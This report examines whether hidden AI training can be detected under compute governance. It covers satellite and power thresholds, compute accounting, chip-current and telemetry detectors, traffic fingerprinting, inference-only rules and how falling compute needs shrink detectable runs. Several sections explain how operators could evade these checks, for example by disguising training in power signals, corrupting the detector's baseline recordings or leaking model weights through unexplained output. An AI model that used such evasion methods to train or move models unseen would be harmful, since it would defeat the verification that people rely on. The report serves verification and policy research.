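| Instrument | Smallest site it would probably find | FLOP that site could perform in 100 days | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free satellite images | 100 MW | 2.5 × 10^26 | Best during construction; little use for existing buildings |
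| High-resolution optical images | 10 MW | 2.5 × 10^25 | Threshold comes from one small test |
| Thermal images | 10 MW | 2.5 × 10^25 | No published search to confirm it |
| Utility records, with cooperation and visits | 1 to 10 MW | 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 | Many similar customers |
| Reporting duty like the EU's | 0.5 MW of IT power | 1.4 × 10^24 | Only as honest as the operator |
| Intelligence and informants | No fixed size | No fixed amount | Depends on how many people know |

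The first figure follows from the Federation's focus on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and from Epoch AI's weaker coverage below 100. The 1-megawatt figure for utility records is optimistic because it assumes that inspectors can visit thousands of sites. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and no help at 100. They see no value in power monitoring for international checks, even at 1,000.

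On these estimates, satellite images would probably reveal an unconcealed site that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. They would probably not reveal one that only reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because it needs just 4 megawatts, and the owner could reduce that further by training for longer. More efficient chips make sites harder to detect. With the chips in Colossus 2, 10 megawatts of IT power would be enough for about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

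Deliberate concealment raises the thresholds by an unknown amount. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. A site in that range could perform 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Sales records provide a rough upper limit, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips have no traceable owner. Intelligence agencies may well do better than these public estimates, but outsiders can't check how much better.

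At an undeclared site, inspectors do not have to decide whether the training is agentic, because an owner who failed to register the chips has already broken the rules and cannot rely on the exemption. But the hidden post-training run of 10^24 FLOP from the earlier example would draw only 0.4 megawatts, about one twenty-fifth of the power draw at which satellite images can be expected to reveal a site. To find it, an authority would need an informant or a record of who bought the 290 chips.

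## Whether hidden agentic training can be detected inside a declared data center

Inspectors at a declared data center have to find out what the chips are doing, and whether an agentic run is missing from the operator's reports or listed there as non-agentic. A large building and high power use aren't evidence of hidden training at such a site, because the operator has a legal reason for both.

### Accounting for the chips' time

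Compute accounting is meant to expose unreported runs by checking that the declared jobs account for all the chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. The hidden post-training run from the earlier examples, 10^24 FLOP over 100 days, would use about 290 of those chips, or 7,000 chip-hours a day. The operator would have to record those hours as something else, such as serving customers or idle time, so inspectors need a way to check every kind of entry.

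In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). The auditors would have to confirm that each company uses the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, depends on such checks, because a company could otherwise do prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors.

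In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable and 19% for serving customers, while 7% is idle. Agentic and predictive training would presumably both fall under the 64%, so an authority enforcing an exemption would need a finer breakdown. It could get one from the log behind the disclosure. Dean and Larsen's sample log records the data each job used, such as a mix of web text or a set of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practices.

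Dean and Larsen expect robust auditing to have an error of about 6%, but no one has tested that estimate on a real company. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of that size amounts to 6,000 chips, about twenty times as many as the hidden run needs.

### What a power meter shows

Inspectors could test the accounts with their own meter on the site's power supply. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits how much work the chips can have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a meter reading cannot exclude. In simplified form, their energy limit is

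hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in other energy use) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose an operator declares 100 operations, and inspectors know only that each uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. If the meter reads 120 units, the declared work may have used all of it, or it may have used 80 and left 40 for hidden work. If a hidden operation can use as little as 0.5 units, inspectors cannot rule out 80 hidden operations. The uncertainty is large in practice because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

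From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues conclude that an energy meter alone could fail to exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This worst case gives the cheater every advantage, but a schedule designed to deceive the meter still hid at least 0.41 times capacity. The limit falls to 0.059 if inspectors can re-run the declared work and the operator accepts the strictest conditions in the study. For 100,000 H100s over 100 days, even that limit would leave room for about 5 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work. Total energy use is therefore far too crude a measure to detect a run of 10^24 FLOP at a site of this size.

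The pattern of power use over time reveals more. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Sudden starts and stops are also visible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that training Meta's Llama 3.1 made a data center's power use jump by tens of megawatts.

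Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter at a data center and wrote a program that tracks the rhythm of training in the power readings, even as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

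Only one of eight simulated disguises, which makes the training less regular, hid many of the five-minute observations. In its strongest form it hid up to 73% of them, but after a full day the program had still detected 87% of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a test on a small model, an operator using this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

These results come from simulated data and concern runs that dominate a site. The main run normally took 90% of the power for AI work, and the smallest share in any test was 20%. The hidden run in the example would take 0.3%. Kimpson and colleagues also treated several small training jobs, each using a little over 1% of the power, as normal background, so they set the alarm threshold high enough to ignore jobs about four times the size of the hidden run. Inspectors would have a better chance with a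 meter on every rack. At about 100 chips per rack, they would need 1,000 meters, and the hidden run would fill three racks. Rack meters would also help if the operator had installed batteries to smooth the load on the grid, because the batteries could flatten the signal at the site's main supply.

### Monitoring individual chips

Kimpson tested an electrical sensor on an Nvidia H200 chip. The sensor clamps around a power cable and measures the current, which Kimpson recorded for 23.4 hours while the chip sat idle, ran a small language model or trained one. Kimpson built the detector using only recordings of permitted work, and it flags anything that looks different. It examines five seconds of current at a time and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive samples look wrong. Most other detectors learn from examples of forbidden training, so they may miss disguises that are not in those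 examples.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This is an excellent result for a single chip, but 100,000 chips with the same false-alarm rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or 270,000 a day. If 290 chips were secretly training and each raised one alarm in the first hour, only about one alarm in 40 would be genuine. Limiting the site to ten false alarms a day would require each chip to average no more than one every 27 years.

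Even the measured false alarm rate is uncertain. The false alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling. Kimpson's test included less than half an hour of declared inference, and though it produced no false alarms, the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

Inspectors could probably dismiss most false alarms by responding only to those that persisted or that appeared on many connected chips at once. A run that lasts for weeks should keep the same few hundred chips in alarm almost continuously, whereas the false alarm on the idle chip was brief. Kimpson did not test this approach on several chips, and an innocent change, such as a new model that nobody had recorded, might also set off alarms on thousands of chips together.

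A single alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike the recordings, and that activity may not have been training. Ordinary computing unrelated to AI kept the detector in alarm 99.8% of the time. The detector also flagged a training run that discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to ask for an explanation but does not prove a violation.

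The method also depends on complete, uncorrupted recordings of permitted work. If one kind of work is missing, the mistake is usually obvious. When Kimpson left out idling, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Corrupted recordings are more dangerous because the failure can go unnoticed. If the operator trains a model while inspectors make the recordings, the detector may classify training as normal. It would then miss hidden training and raise no alarms on honest work.

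An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson used idle time to set the alarm threshold but left it out of the recordings the detector learned from. The detector then missed all 188 episodes. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run known training to check that the detector flags it. In such a check, a working detector flagged all the known training, while the silently failing one flagged 0.17%.

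Inspectors could also use the sensors that manufacturers build into chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The study recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models. Its classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

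Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier, which learned to recognize every disguise it had seen. Its accuracy was only 43 to 87% against the hardest unfamiliar disguises, which they designed knowing how the classifier works. Training across several chips was much harder to disguise, partly because communication between the chips left further clues, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. A hidden run on 290 chips would belong to this category that is easier to detect, though the tests used at most eight chips at a time.

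The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. If all 100,000 chips at a site were doing the kinds of permitted work in the study, a single check would flag about 3,000 of them. Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before acting, but they would then miss more training.

A more basic problem is that these readings come from the operator's own hardware. Rahman and Tajdari say that inspectors could rely on them only if chips had tamper-resistant sensors, signed each reading and protected the monitoring software from replacement. A cloud provider can more easily trust readings about a customer, because the provider controls the machines and the customer cannot change the readings. The method could therefore be useful for monitoring rented chips well before inspectors can use it on an operator they distrust.

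### Fingerprinting traffic and repeating declared work

Sensors measure how a chip behaves, but inspectors need data to find out what it computed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford research paper, proposes a device for every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device computes fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, while the operator stores the data. Inspectors can later choose some fingerprints and require the operator to submit the matching data to secure computers, which check it without revealing it.

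The device also rewrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal and removes signals in the timing. Each side can check the equipment it does not trust by observing copies of the light signals, so the two governments would not need to agree on a processor they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the design. They estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. The design assumes that someone guards the building, since fingerprints on cables would not stop anyone from carrying out a disk.

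The device is meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving the data center unnoticed, which would matter to a violator who wanted to use the finished agent elsewhere. It would not reveal the training while it takes place.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme in which inspectors would then choose a random sample of the stored records. Secure computers would rerun the recorded work and report only what both sides have agreed to disclose. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the same idea to detect the theft of a model. A language model produces its answers by a known process, so a computer with the same model, prompt and random numbers should get almost the same answer. Anyone who hides parts of a stolen model in the answers has to change those answers, and repeating the work can expose the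 changes.

When inspectors repeat the work, the answers match only approximately because chips do not always produce identical results, and even a small error can make the check useless. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verifying inference, current prototypes leave about 1% of output unexplained. If each rack were limited to 100 kilobytes per second, as the essay considers, 1% of the output from 1,000 racks would be a megabyte per second, enough to carry a 100-gigabyte model out of the building in 28 hours. If inspectors could reduce the unexplained share to 0.01%, it would take almost four months.

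Repeating declared jobs can also correct the chip-hours in the accounts, but inspectors cannot sample a job the operator never recorded. Such a job can appear only as unexplained time, and the hidden run's 0.3% is much smaller than the errors researchers currently expect.

### The dispute over allowing only inference

All these methods are easier to apply if the rules allow inference but ban all training. Plan A would begin with such a ban, and Kimpson treats idling and inference as the permitted work, which fits this rule exactly. Inspectors could also limit communication between servers, which hampers training much more than inference.

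*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* doubts that this would slow developers much without stricter checks. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks are inference and use much of the compute, while updating its parameters uses less. A monitored site could therefore do most of the computation for agentic training while appearing to serve users, if the updates ran on chips that inspectors did not know about.

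The essay assumes that a government might hide about 5% of its chips. It notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of 15%. It concludes that inspectors would need at least one of three measures:

- accounting for more than 95% of the computing power or memory at monitored sites
- erasing the chips' memory every few minutes
- repeating outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry anything else

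When the essay was written, nobody had demonstrated any of these measures at the necessary level. A later note is more optimistic, predicting some prototypes within months and calling both memory accounting and repeated outputs "probably workable". The essay estimates that strict checks could delay developers by at least a year, unless AI systems quickly found new training methods that needed less communication.

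The best accounting estimates narrowly miss the essay's requirement. Dean and Larsen's error is about 6%, and the strictest power check leaves 5.9% of capacity unexplained, although the two figures measure different things. The requirement is also meant to slow the leading developers, not to catch every small run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5% of the chips could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or 17 times the compute of the hidden run in the example.

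Repeating outputs may detect hidden reinforcement learning better than accounting does. Developers typically update the model every few minutes during this training, so its attempts would soon stop matching those of the declared model. However, inspectors can compare only the attempts they record, and Cankaya and colleagues' device doesn't record those that stay inside the building. Additional taps between the chips could record them, and Cankaya and colleagues say they will describe such taps in later work.

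An inference-only rule would leave no room for a Scientist AI exemption, which requires inspectors to check the training itself.

### When some of the training is legal

Kimpson's results do not apply to a site where predictive training is legal. Inspectors would have to include that training in their recordings, and the detector might then accept other training too. The test with corrupted recordings suggests that this is a serious risk. The detector stopped flagging any of a separate training run before training made up even a tenth of the recordings it learned from. Training that ran alongside inference remained detectable at higher shares, which offers some hope because reinforcement learning also combines the two, but this was a single run on one chip. Neither Kimpson nor Rahman and Tajdari list reinforcement learning among the kinds of training they tested.

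The simulated power meter has a similar limitation. Kimpson and colleagues warn that their program would also react to permitted training, and that inspectors would struggle to tell which run caused a signal or how large that run was.

One remedy is to keep exempt training in a separate part of the site, with its own meters and no fast connection to the other chips. Inspectors could then enforce an inference-only rule everywhere else and treat any sign of training there as suspicious. They would need to do the harder work of examining the training itself only on the chips assigned to the exempt run. If a 10^25 FLOP run used 2,900 of the site's 100,000 chips, that would be about 3% of them.

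To check those chips, inspectors could ask the developer to register a fingerprint of the training data before the run begins. Predictive pre-training usually uses existing data, while in reinforcement learning the model creates new data by acting. Inspectors would choose random steps from the training transcript, the record that Shavit's design requires. For each step, secure computers would check that the data belonged to the registered collection and that the declared training method turned one version of the model into the next.

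Inspectors could detect hidden agentic training by checking a small random sample of the steps in a training transcript. If an operator mixed 10^24 FLOP of agentic training into a declared predictive run of 10^25 FLOP, about one-eleventh of the transcript would be agentic, assuming that all steps are equally large. Checking 32 random steps would give a 95% chance of finding at least one agentic step. If agentic steps made up only 1% of the transcript, inspectors would have to check about 300. This method cannot find steps that the operator left out of the transcript, so inspectors would still need an account of how the chips' time was used and random samples of the chips' memory.

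Network traffic inside the site could provide further evidence. A model that practices writing code or using a web browser must exchange messages with the programs that simulate those tasks, while a predictive run mainly reads stored data. Taps between the AI chips and the site's other servers would probably show the difference, although a developer may also have honest reasons to test an exempt model on such tasks.

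Inspectors should also compare the models in use with the registered ones. If an exempt model's parameters no longer match the fingerprint from the end of its declared run, someone has trained or otherwise modified it since. This check works even for very small runs, and inspectors don't have to catch the training as it happens. But it covers only models on monitored chips, and it may come too late to prevent the training.

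Even a perfectly accurate transcript may not show whether the training was agentic. A developer could train a model to predict recordings of another agent's actions. Every step would use registered data and an ordinary predictive method, yet the model might learn to behave like the agent. To judge such a run, inspectors would have to sample the data and test the finished model, and both are among the secrets that owners most want to protect.

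## How low the detection threshold must go as algorithms become more efficient

The detection thresholds discussed so far are fixed amounts of training compute, such as 10^26 or 10^24 FLOP. But an authority cares about what the finished model can do, and developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. A monitoring system that does not improve will therefore miss increasingly capable models.

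### How researchers measure the gain

Researchers express an improvement in algorithmic efficiency as the compute the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same one. If the old method takes 10^25 FLOP and the new one takes 2 × 10^24, the gain is fivefold. Better training data also counts toward the gain, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the broader term "software progress".

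One way to estimate the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is to pick a level of capability and track how fast the least training compute used to reach it falls. The result can depend on very few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone, a fivefold gain every month would compound to a more than 200-million-fold gain in a year.

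The other approach is to fit a statistical model to the compute, capability and release date of many models. This makes better use of the data but relies on assumptions, such as all developers having equally good methods at any given time. Both approaches require figures for how much compute each model took, which many companies keep secret.

For several years, the usual estimate was that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. This figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Scher and colleagues rely on a threefold rate in their draft treaty, as do Seferis and Fist in their method for cloud providers. With updated data, Epoch AI gives the 2024 estimate a 95% range of 1.5 to 64.

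### Why recent estimates differ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the method stays the same, and attributes the remaining progress at the frontier to better methods. Its central estimate is a sixfold gain in efficiency per year, but the result could range from no gain to fiftyfold depending on which Llama family is used.

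MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, gives a much higher estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, the required compute fell 16-fold or about 60-fold per year, depending on how Scher averaged results across capability levels. Taking other studies into account, Scher expected about a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

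Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can use distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capability with about 3% of the training compute. The speed of catching up is also more relevant to detection, because someone training in secret would probably be content to reproduce what a leading company has already achieved, and might be able to distill that company's model.

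Critics had good reasons to doubt the 60-fold figure. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one critic pointed out that the method's results vary greatly with the level of capability, with the main results ranging from a twofold to a 30,000-fold gain per year. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute when they answer. Yet the same critic predicted that the compute needed to match one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. Both sides thus expected a much faster decline than threefold a year.

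Some low estimates partly or mainly measure inference efficiency, the cost of running a finished model, rather than training efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that several well-known figures of three- or fourfold per year mix the two. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a rate equivalent to 2.5-fold per year, based mainly on inference. That rate helps in estimating how many copies of an agent someone could run, but it is little help in estimating how small a training run could be.

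Other low estimates come from experiments with very small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. They found a 1.57-fold gain per year. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models only a 3.7-fold gain. They warn that many improvements may help only in larger runs.

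Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the LSTM, a type of neural network common before 2017, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Most of the smaller improvements they tested helped equally at every size, but together these gave less than a tenfold gain.

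From these results, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 together raised efficiency 76-fold for tiny models but about 3,400-fold for runs of 10^22 FLOP, or 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold per year. The estimate for the larger runs is an extrapolation, because the largest experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but would like to see the experiment repeated with much more compute.

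If gains do depend on scale, smaller hidden runs would benefit less from new methods. This is more reassuring about runs on a handful of chips than about a run of 10^24 FLOP, which is about a million times larger than anything in these experiments and could probably use most of the same methods as a frontier run.

The gain may also depend on the skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the upper limit on the score developers could get from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits based on earlier models still fitted later ones closely, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. Agentic skills may well behave more like mathematics, since developers use reinforcement learning to improve both.

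| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Not given | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small models |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.5 to 1.65 | Pre-training of small models, 2019–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | Mostly pre-training, frontier models |
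| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 | Catching up, including post-training |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training, including post-training |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold is probably the most useful single figure for detection, because it includes post-training. Anson Ho, who made that guess and also led the work behind the threefold and sixfold estimates, says it could change from one day to the next. A cautious authority should plan for tenfold.

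### How quickly a run shrinks

If the yearly gain stays constant, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls as follows:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ g^t

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of F in log(F)/log(g) years. A fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 100, takes about 11 years if g is 1.5, 4.2 years if g is 3, and two years if g is 10.

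The next table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, assuming H100 chips, 40% utilization and a 100-day run, as before.

| Time from now | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 29,000 chips, 41 MW | 29,000 chips, 41 MW | 29,000 chips, 41 MW |
| 1 year | 19,000 chips, 27 MW | 9,700 chips, 14 MW | 2,900 chips, 4 MW |
| 2 years | 13,000 chips, 18 MW | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 290 chips, 0.4 MW |
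| 4 years | 5,700 chips, 8 MW | 360 chips, 0.5 MW | 3 chips, 4 kW |

The bottom right cell is hard to believe because a constant tenfold gain would let a home computer train a 2026 frontier model by 2030. If gains depend on scale, progress should slow long before then. The figures for the first two years are more plausible, and they are enough to cause problems for most instruments.

The table below shows how long each method could still detect this run, using the rough thresholds from the earlier sections. For Baker and colleagues' methods, it uses the lower limit they set, about 10^25 FLOP.

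| Method | Smallest run it would probably find | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free satellite images | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Already too small | Already too small | Already too small |
| High-resolution or thermal images | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.4 years | 15 months | 7 months |
| Verification by Baker and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| Electricity records, at best | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.1 years | 3.4 years | 19 months |
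| Reporting duty for sites above 0.5 MW | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 10.5 years | 3.9 years | 22 months |

These periods assume that the dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and nobody knows whether that is right. If it takes only 10^25, satellite images are already too coarse to detect the training run, and every other period in the table is 2.1 years shorter if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, or one year shorter if it grows tenfold.

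More efficient chips shorten the time during which any method that depends on electricity use can detect a run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the work AI chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the power needed for a given capability would fall almost fivefold a year, and high-resolution images would stop revealing the run after 11 months instead of 15. An inventory that tracks new chips from the factory would slow this decline, because most violators would have only old chips.

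Smaller runs are also easier to divide among sites. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that runs above current legal thresholds could be spread over sites too small to require registration. It recommends registering sites by chip memory as well as computing power.

The yearly efficiency gain could also increase. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and Tadepalli models whether this could make progress keep accelerating even without more chips or human researchers. The conditions for such acceleration held in 49% of his simulations. He stresses that this figure is not a probability, and his model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of training compute holds progress back. But an authority that lowers its thresholds on a fixed schedule would be badly prepared if progress did accelerate this way.

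### Post-training on an existing model

The tables above describe a model trained from scratch. A violator who starts from an exempt or published model needs to hide only the agentic post-training.

The compute for this stage depends on how much the model practices. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) breaks it down for a common method of reinforcement learning. For each parameter and each token in the model's practice attempts, the chips perform about two operations to generate the attempt and six to update the model. Some versions also compare the attempt with a fixed copy of the model, which adds another two. The total is

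reinforcement learning compute = 8 to 10 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 30 billion parameters on one trillion tokens would take between 2.4 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, the amount in the earlier examples of hidden training, would take three to four trillion tokens.

Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time generating text. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes a utilization of 5 to 20% for this stage, compared with the 40% assumed in the earlier examples. A hidden 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore need between 580 and 2,300 H100s instead of 290, and up to 3 megawatts of power. That is still too little for satellite images to reveal. At a declared site with 100,000 chips, however, the run would use 0.6 to 2.3% of the chips instead of 0.3%, which gives inspectors a better chance of noticing the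 missing chip-hours.

Epoch AI also assumes only 15 to 35% for pre-training, so large runs may need more chips than the earlier tables suggest.

The amount of reinforcement learning a capable agent needs has changed quickly. According to *How well does RL scale?*, the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, needed only about 1% more training compute than the models they started from. Developers then scaled up reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove 18 months of improvements. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

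*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the software company Cursor used more compute for reinforcement learning on its coding model Composer 1.5 than was used to pre-train the underlying model. This secondhand account of a specialized product does not establish what is normal at the largest laboratories, but it does show that the old figure of 1% is no longer safe to assume.

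The table shows what different shares would mean for a model with 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. It assumes 10% utilization and a 100-day run.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute | FLOP | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the first reasoning models | 10^23 | 120 | 0.2 MW |
| 10% | 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.6 MW |
| 100%, roughly the reported level for Composer 1.5 | 10^25 | 12,000 | 16 MW |

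The trend toward more reinforcement learning makes hidden training easier to detect if a dangerous agent needs as much of it as the best commercial products do. The hidden stage would then need thousands of chips, and inspectors might be able to see the building from above. But companies use that much because they want their agents to beat competitors', and a violator could settle for less.

The compute needed for a given skill is also likely to fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, though it describes the data as thin. No reliable estimate of the yearly gain exists, because companies publish so little about their post-training compute. Anthropic has informally given a figure of threefold per year, without explaining it. At that rate, a skill that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today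 would take 10^23 in about two years.

An exemption also removes much of the protection that scale might offer. If the best methods work well only in large runs, someone who secretly trains a small model from scratch gains little from them. But the developer of a large exempt model can legally get their full benefit, and so can a violator who obtains that model. Each new generation of exempt models would give the violator a better starting point without requiring a larger hidden run.

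### Whether the strongest models stay visible

*Mechanisms* describes what Pilz, Heim and Brown call the "performance effect", in which developers with the most compute can also use more efficient algorithms to build even better models. An authority that cares only about the most capable models at any given time could therefore keep monitoring the largest users of compute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, the largest run would grow from 500 to 2,500 times the size of a hidden 10^24 FLOP run within a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the top models' progress to more compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold in its data. Better methods mattered more for small models. The compute needed to reach one fixed benchmark score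 fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP.

The compute used in the largest training runs has not grown steadily. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The shift to post-training is one likely reason.

Whether the performance effect makes hidden runs less worrying depends on the kind of danger. If the danger is that one country gains a decisive lead over another, a hidden model matters less each year as it falls further behind. Plan A relies on this reasoning when it tolerates some hidden chips. But if a model becomes dangerous at a certain level of ability, for example because it can help someone make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous even if stronger models exist elsewhere. Those stronger models might help with defense, but someone would still have to find the hidden model or prepare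 for what it could do.

A ban on large runs would also cancel the effect. If no one may legally train above 10^24 FLOP, the strongest legal models stop getting more compute, and a secret run of 10^25 FLOP could produce the most capable new model in the world. With an exemption, the largest runs could continue to grow, but they would produce the models that a violator would most like to use as a starting point.

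### Lowering the legal threshold

To keep the legal threshold at the same level of capability, an authority would have to divide it by g every year. It would have to estimate g, and any error would compound. Suppose it lowers a threshold of 10^25 FLOP threefold a year for three years, to 3.7 × 10^23, while the true gain is tenfold a year. A model trained just below the new threshold would then be as capable as one trained with 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of the period, which is 37 times the intended limit.

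A run registry could make such mistakes less likely. Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure mainly because outsiders don't know how much compute the leading models took. A registry would contain these figures, with pre-training and post-training listed separately. If the authority also tested each registered model on the same private set of tasks, it could calculate the yearly efficiency gain itself and adjust the threshold to match. The estimate would still miss any method that a violator discovered and kept secret.

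The threshold may need its first revision before a law takes effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that, by the time governments adopt its limit of 10^24 FLOP, models trained with that much compute could be much more capable than they were when the limit was chosen.

Lowering the legal threshold does not by itself lower the detection threshold. In Shavit's sampling scheme, if the run to be detected shrinks threefold a year while the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold, the number of inspections must grow nearly eightfold each year. The 232 inspectors in Shavit's worldwide example would have to grow to about 14,000 after two years. Automatic monitoring could reduce the need for visits, but it would have to improve at the same pace.

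Each reduction in the threshold also brings more honest developers under the rules. A lower threshold for post-training alone would affect fewer of them if it applied only to models above a certain size or capability. This limit would also better target the risk of exempting post-training, since hidden post-training is dangerous only when the underlying model is already strong.

### Slowing the research itself

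Scher and colleagues want to restrict research so that the compute needed for a dangerous model falls more slowly. Work by Gundlach and colleagues gives this idea some support. They suggest that limits on computing power, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because some of the most valuable methods look unremarkable in small experiments. Researchers who cannot run large experiments might never discover them. If this is right, a ban on large runs would slow the fall in the compute needed even without separate rules for research.

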